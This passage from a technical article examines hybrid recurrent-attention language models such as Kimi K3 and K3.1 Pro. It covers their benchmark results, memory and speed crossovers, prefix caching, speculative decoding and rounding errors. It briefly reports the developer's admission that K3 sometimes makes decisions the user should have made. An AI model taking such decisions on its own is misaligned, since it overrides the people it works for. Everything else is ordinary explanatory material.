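| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | very long software tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
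| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

Moonshot AI writes that K3 still trails both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overall, but the results in the model card look better for K3 than that. Excluding vision tests, K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 of the 34 tests with results for both, and higher than Fable 5 on 13 of 33. Some of these margins are tiny. Fable 5 also hit a fallback on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks (presumably a weaker model or setting took over), which may have lowered its score.

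K3's clearest deficits are on HLE and CritPt, which consist of short, extremely hard questions, and it did best of the six models on the card at reasoning over long documents. If its recurrent layers were losing information it needed, it should have done worst on the long documents. A memory problem is still possible, because K3's chains of thought on the hard questions may be very long, but missing knowledge or weaker training would explain the pattern at least as well.

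BrowseComp is a more direct test. K3 scored 91.2 when the software compressed its history whenever the history reached 300K tokens, and 90.4 with the full million-token context and no compression. If K3 lost track of its own history, its score should have dropped by more than 0.8 points, although many of the searches may never have reached 300K tokens.

Moonshot AI lists three limitations of K3. It sometimes makes decisions that the user should have made. Its user experience is noticeably behind that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its output can become very unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass back all of its earlier reasoning, or if it takes over a conversation that another model began.

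The last of these matters for memory. In the model card's example, K3 thinks of five numbers and tells the user three of them. When the user later asks for the other two, K3 should find them in its earlier reasoning. K3 therefore has to keep every chain of thought from the conversation, as M2 does. Moonshot AI attributes the instability to how it trained the model and doesn't mention KDA. A Transformer trained the same way could well have the same problem.

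The company's main demonstrations are long runs with tools. In one, K3 worked alone for 48 hours and designed a small chip that could run a tiny language model. In another, it took about two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks, checking more than 20 papers and writing over 3,000 lines of code. These runs are limited evidence about K3's internal memory, because files and program output can hold intermediate results, as external memory did for the small models of Malach and colleagues.

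### Sparse attention replaces the last full-attention layers

In October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more post-training computation. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, between GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On the company's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on a combined index. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) adds that it outscored a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Transformer.

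Raschka found that K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention over at most 2,048 earlier tokens per step. In a million-token context, that is about one token in 512.

K3.1 Pro is the largest example of a pattern that spread during 2026:

| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Sparse-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-SALA | February 2026 | 75%, lightning attention | 25% |
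| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | three in four, Gated DeltaNet | one in four |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | by September 2026 | 34 of 45, KDA | 11 of 45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 69 of 93, KDA | 24 of 93 |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | November 2026 | three in four, KDA | one in four |

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes the last row's vision-language model, which has 32 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. Li Na gives the layouts of the Qwen and GLM models.

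The five models' nearly identical ratios are weaker evidence that one attention layer in four is right than five independent searches would be. The developers borrowed from one another. GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, combines Moonshot AI's KDA with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Youtu-VL 2.0 uses the same two methods. Developers who adopt a published design have good reason to keep its ratio.

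Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation, released in November, also uses three KDA layers for every attention layer but keeps full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that in Yandex's own tests, on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points and the score on a knowledge test by 5. The Kimi team's 48-billion-parameter models showed no consistent gap in mathematics. Yandex's tests compare one recurrent layer with another, so they don't show whether a hybrid beats a Transformer.

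MiniMax's worry about hidden losses also applies to this newer design. Full-attention layers gave a hybrid access to the whole context, and designers kept them partly as a safeguard. K3.1 Pro, which lacks these layers, scored higher than K3, but it also had much more reinforcement learning, which could hide a loss of a few points. If Moonshot AI swapped the layers after pre-training, as its description of a post-trained K3 implies, it made the same kind of late change that failed for M2. Unlike a sliding window, though, sparse attention can still reach distant tokens.

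### What a release can and can't show

Kimi K3 answers part of the question that Scholak left open. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and three-quarters of its layers are recurrent, yet it learned to reason by reinforcement learning and competes with the strongest closed models on long tasks. This makes it hard to argue that recurrent layers rule out strong reasoning at scale. But every large model in this group, including K3, keeps attention in about a quarter of its layers, so K3 is not evidence that a purely recurrent model would do as well.

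K3's results don't establish that a Transformer with the same budget would have been no better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the architectures of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4. K3's wins and losses against these models therefore aren't evidence for or against recurrent layers, because the closed models might contain recurrent layers themselves and their training budgets are unknown.

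Comparing K3 with open Transformers doesn't settle the question either. M2.7, a later version of M2 with full attention in every layer, has about a tenth as many active parameters as K3 but scored 89.8 on GPQA-Diamond, less than four points lower. That could mean full attention is very efficient, or that scores on the test are so close to the ceiling that K3's extra 90 billion active parameters could add little.

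The companies' choices are some evidence, since they had private experiments to guide them. But MiniMax reversed its choice despite having run 3,700 experiments, so an initial choice shouldn't count for much. Moonshot AI's decision to keep KDA in K3.1 Pro after seeing it work at full scale is stronger evidence. Even so, a company may reasonably accept a model that is slightly worse per token if it costs much less to run, so continued use suggests only that any loss from recurrent layers is small enough to be worth the savings.

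Nobody is likely to pay for a second 2.8-trillion-parameter training run just to compare K3 with a Transformer. MiniMax could help at far lower cost by publishing the multi-hop tests on which its hybrid fell behind, along with the scores. Other researchers could then run those tests on Kimi Linear and the full-attention model that Zhang and colleagues trained beside it, to see whether the deficit appears with KDA too.

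## Does the lower cost survive in real use?

Moonshot AI kept its recurrent layers after running them at full scale, which suggests that they save money. How much they save depends on text length and on serving software originally written for attention.

### Where a fixed state starts to pay

A recurrent layer takes up its full memory from the first token, while a KV cache starts empty and grows. The crossover length is the number of tokens at which the two use equal memory or equal computation. Sun puts both crossovers at a few thousand tokens in theory.

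Kimi K3's dimensions show where such a figure comes from. Each KDA head keeps a table of 128 × 128 numbers. An ordinary attention head's cache would reach that size after 64 tokens. But K3's attention layers use latent attention, which compresses the cache for all 96 heads into 576 numbers per token, about 42 times fewer than ordinary attention. The blogger codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's 69 KDA layers need 221.55 MiB per request. If those layers used latent attention instead, they would need 79,488 bytes per token and would reach the same size at about 2,923 tokens.

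That calculation assumes the state is stored in 16-bit numbers. vLLM, the serving program, stores K3's recurrent tables in 32-bit numbers, which raises the fixed part to about 429 MiB and the crossover to about 5,650 tokens. The table uses the larger state and compares K3 with the same model using latent attention in all 93 layers.

| Tokens in context | Latent attention in all layers | K3's hybrid |
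|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 105 MiB | 456 MiB |
| 8,192 | 837 MiB | 645 MiB |
| 32,768 | 3.3 GiB | 1.3 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 105 GiB | 27 GiB |

The saving can't exceed 3.9 times, because the 24 remaining attention layers still store every token.

The crossover for speed is different. An attention layer only reads its cache, while a KDA layer reads its state and writes it back at every token. SemiAnalysis (2026) estimates that a KDA head of width D does about 7D² arithmetic operations per token and moves about 8D² bytes, or less than one operation per byte moved. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer chip, can do roughly 330 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Memory bandwidth would therefore limit its speed, and its arithmetic units would sit almost idle.

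The traffic across all of K3's KDA layers is about 868 MB per token. Latent attention in their place would read less than that per token until the context reached about 10,900 tokens. Because its reads start small and grow with the context, a chain of thought that begins with a short prompt must reach about 22,000 tokens before the two cumulative totals are equal. For a single request, both amounts are small beside the roughly 52 GB of 4-bit weights that K3 reads for each token. They matter more when many requests run together, because those requests share the weight reads.

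### Measurements on real chips

*Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami et al., 2025) timed small models on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and on a much weaker embedded chip. On the RTX 4090, it compared the Transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B with a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, running one request at a time and generating 256 tokens.

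| | Short prompt | 32K-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Transformer 1.9 times faster | Mamba-2 2.65 times faster |
| Time per later token | Transformer 1.1 times faster | Mamba-2 3 times faster |

Transformers kept their advantage up to about 8K tokens. At 57K tokens, state-space models were up to four times as fast, and one of them used 370 joules, compared with 1,492 for a Transformer. The Transformers ran out of memory at about 65K tokens, while state-space models could handle texts four times as long.

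Mitra and colleagues also tested a hybrid, Falcon-H1-1.5B. With a 57K-token prompt, it produced its first token after 2.95 seconds, compared with 1.35 seconds for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and 8.24 seconds for the Transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the hybrid scored 49.4%, Mamba-2 36.1% and Qwen2.5 47.1%. The hybrid thus kept the Transformer's accuracy on this test and most of Mamba-2's speedup.

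For long chains of thought, the time to generate each token after the first matters most, and 256 tokens of output is a short test of it. Mitra and colleagues also used the basic Hugging Face software, which manages memory less efficiently than a production server, so their tests probably ran out of memory sooner than a production server would.

In one test, how much K3 slowed on longer inputs depended heavily on the serving software. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports running K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips with ten requests at once. When the input grew 3.1-fold, from 64K to 200K tokens, generation slowed by a factor of 3.29 with vLLM but only 1.25 with SGLang. Although three-quarters of K3's layers are recurrent, with vLLM it slowed about as much as a pure attention model might.

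The main cause was the setting for how the attention cache was stored across the eight chips. The SGLang run divided the cache by token position, so each chip read an eighth of it, while every chip in the vLLM run held and read a full copy. The runs differed in other ways too, and vLLM was 1.5 times as fast overall at 64K tokens, so the test isn't enough to rank the two programs.

### Reusing text the server has already read

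An agent sends its whole history back to the server at every step. With prefix caching, the server keeps what it computed for the earlier part and processes only the new text. In a typical coding request described by codepointer, the history is 400K tokens and the new text is 4K, so a server that has lost the cache must process about a hundred times as many tokens. Moonshot AI reports that over 90% of K3's input in coding work comes from the cache. At launch, the company charged $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones.

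Prefix caching is easy with attention, because the entries for earlier tokens never change and the server can reuse them up to any point. A KDA layer overwrites its state at every token, so to return to an earlier position the server needs a copy of the state saved there. vLLM (2026) describes this as the hardest part of supporting K3.

Saving a copy of the state after every token would cancel the memory savings. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the state takes about 54 MB per request on each of eight chips, while K3's attention layers add about 27 KB per token. One copy of the state therefore takes as much memory as about 2,000 tokens of attention cache.

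Servers instead save occasional snapshots. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes three rules for choosing where:

- Save one at regular intervals, for example every 32K tokens.
- Save one at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next request usually repeats that prompt.
- Save one at any other shared boundary, such as the end of a common system prompt, when a second request reaches it. The third request can then reuse it.

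SGLang also saves a snapshot where two conversations diverge, since later branches are likely to start there. If a request diverges between snapshots, the server reprocesses the text from the nearest earlier snapshot onward.

Another problem was that vLLM used to recognize a shared prefix only at the boundaries of the large memory blocks that hold K3's state, so two nearly identical prompts could share nothing. The new version can match a prefix partway through a block. It copies the saved state before a request extends it, so other requests can still use the original.

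Snapshots use up part of the memory that recurrent layers save. In a million-token context, taking one every 32K tokens produces 32 snapshots, which add about 13 GiB to the 27 GiB K3 uses for the live request. Using latent attention in every layer would take 3.8 times as much memory as K3 without snapshots, but only about 2.6 times as much as K3 with them. However, a server can move snapshots to cheaper memory.

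A server can run out of memory even with the smaller cache. SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, with a median of 142K input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn. Eight B300 chips had room for about 3.25 million cached tokens. With more than eight sessions at once, the sessions pushed each other's caches out of memory, and the share of input served from the cache fell below 10%, when 95% was possible.

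A math problem with a short prompt hardly needs prefix caching. Difficulties with caching mainly affect agents, and recurrent layers should also save the most on agents' long histories.

### Undoing rejected guesses

Speculative decoding speeds up generation with a small draft model that guesses the next several tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. In vLLM, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. K3 accepted about 4.73 tokens per step in coding and 2.61 in creative writing, which is less predictable.

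When speculative decoding rejects guessed tokens, an attention layer can delete their cache entries, but a recurrent layer has already mixed them into its state. The server can save the whole state after every guess so that it can go back to an earlier one. For K3, each saved state takes 64 KB per head and layer, so saving eight steps across all 69 KDA layers takes about 3.2 GiB per request.

SGLang uses ReplaySSM, which leaves the last confirmed state unchanged and stores only the inputs to each update: the key, the value and the numbers that control forgetting and writing. Once the server knows which guessed tokens were right, it replays their updates from the confirmed state. This cuts the extra memory by a factor of 32, to roughly 100 MiB per request. The first version recalculated the forgetting factors with a slightly different formula, which made the state drift even though every output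 still looked correct. The developers fixed this by storing the original factors, and the replayed state now matches an ordinary run bit for bit.

With speculative decoding, SGLang runs K3 at 423 tokens per second for one request. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Nvidia engineers had reached 842 tokens per second with vLLM on 16 GB300 chips. These figures show that a hybrid can keep up, but transformers also gain from speculative decoding, so the speedup isn't an advantage of recurrence.

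### Rounding errors

Rounding errors can build up in a recurrent state because every token updates it. Merrill and colleagues had to store Olmo Hybrid's state in 32-bit numbers to recover its scores.

Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to rounding differences. One program generates the chains of thought, and another computes the probabilities that the model learns from. If the two round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which makes the training signal wrong. Sun recalls "serious precision issues" during MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning. MiniMax reports that the mismatch kept rewards from rising until the developers computed the network's output layer in 32-bit numbers. The largest errors came from that layer, so the recurrent state was only part of the problem.

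Moonshot AI changed KDA itself for K3. When K3 reads a prompt, its software processes 16 tokens at a time and divides by the product of their decay factors. In Kimi Linear, a factor could come arbitrarily close to zero, and the division could overflow. K3 keeps every factor above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The product of 16 such factors is above e⁻⁸⁰, so dividing by it multiplies a value by at most about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is within the 16-bit format's limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The change prevents overflow but doesn't make the state more exact.

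The documentation for LMCache, a program that stores caches outside the chip, warns that Kimi Linear can still generate different text from a cached prefix than from a fresh run when the server is busy. It recommends comparing scores instead of individual tokens.

### Many samples at once

Sampling several answers to the same prompt changes the point at which a hybrid uses less memory than a Transformer. A Transformer's answers share the prompt's cache and need separate memory only for their continuations. A hybrid also reads the prompt once, but each answer needs its own copy of the recurrent state before the model generates its first token.

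The table applies K3's figures to 64 answers, with a 32-bit state and one copy of each cache entry.

| Shared prompt | Length of each answer | Latent attention in all layers | K3's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 13 GiB | 30 GiB |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 23 GiB | 33 GiB |
| 500 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 209 GiB | 81 GiB |
| 100,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 219 GiB | 83 GiB |

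In the second row, the hybrid still needs more memory, even though each context is about 102,000 tokens long, far beyond the crossover for a single request. With this many samples, the comparison depends mainly on how many tokens each sample generates, rather than on total context length. Hybrids therefore suit many long chains of thought much better than many short answers.

The length at which a hybrid starts to save memory depends on the attention layers it replaces. Llama-3-8B stores 4 KiB per token in each layer, compared with 1.1 KiB for K3's attention layers, so replacing a Llama layer with a recurrent one saves memory at a shorter length. If every chip keeps a full copy of the attention cache, as in the vLLM test, K3's hybrid starts to save memory after only about 700 tokens.

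The fixed state also limits how many samples a server can run at once. SGLang's documentation lists a K3 configuration in which the memory reserved for recurrent states holds 101 requests, or 68 with speculative decoding. LMSYS describes an optional fix that puts states and attention caches in one shared memory pool, so neither can run out while the other has free space.

### A recurrent layer designed for generation

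Lahoti and colleagues designed Mamba-3 to use computing capacity that other recurrent layers leave idle. Mamba-2 writes one key-value pair into its state per token, while one version of Mamba-3 writes several at once by multiplying matrices instead of vectors. The chip still reads and writes the state only once per token, so the layer can do up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time.

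At 1.5 billion parameters, this version scored an average of 2.2 points higher than a Transformer on standard language tests, 1.9 higher than Mamba-2 and 1.8 higher than Gated DeltaNet. It also predicted text as well as a Mamba-2 model with twice its state size, and the smaller state halved the time per token. Each update already includes the previous token's input, so with another small change the layer doesn't need the short convolution that other recurrent layers rely on.

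These gains may not all carry over to long chains of thought. A state half the size can hold at most half as many bits, and average prediction loss is a weak measure of exact recall. Mamba-3's extra arithmetic also saves less in a hybrid, where attention layers account for a growing share of the work as the chain gets longer.

### Cheaper attention

Sparse attention avoids most of these obstacles. Its cache never overwrites old entries, so a server can cut it at any point and delete rejected guesses. vLLM supported MiniMax M3 with both prefix caching and speculative decoding from the day of the model's release (vLLM, 2026). Selecting which tokens to read does add implementation work. In DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, this step needed its own cache layout and separate code for reading prompts and generating text (vLLM, 2025).

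Attention caches also compress well. vLLM's support for Kimi K3.1 Pro stores the attention layers' latent vectors in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. If the all-attention version of K3 did this too, the memory crossover would move from about 5,650 tokens to about 11,300 with 8-bit numbers or 22,600 with 4-bit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has an even smaller cache, at 890 bytes per token. K3's fixed state alone takes as much memory as that model's cache for about 500,000 tokens, though the two models differ in size.

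Prices don't suggest that recurrence has made K3 cheap. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) compares the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. K3.1 Pro costs $12, a third less than K3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which both use sparse attention, each cost $0.75 outside peak hours. The 16-fold difference can't be attributed to architecture, because K3.1 Pro is the stronger model and prices include profit margins.

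Some companies are betting on sparse attention for very long contexts. On December 2, 2026, the startup Subquadratic released Savant, which uses it to offer a context of 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, also reports that the company says its customers usually limit themselves to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even when a model accepts a million. These figures are the company's own. The size of the context window doesn't show how well Savant reasons over that much text or how fast it generates a long chain of thought.
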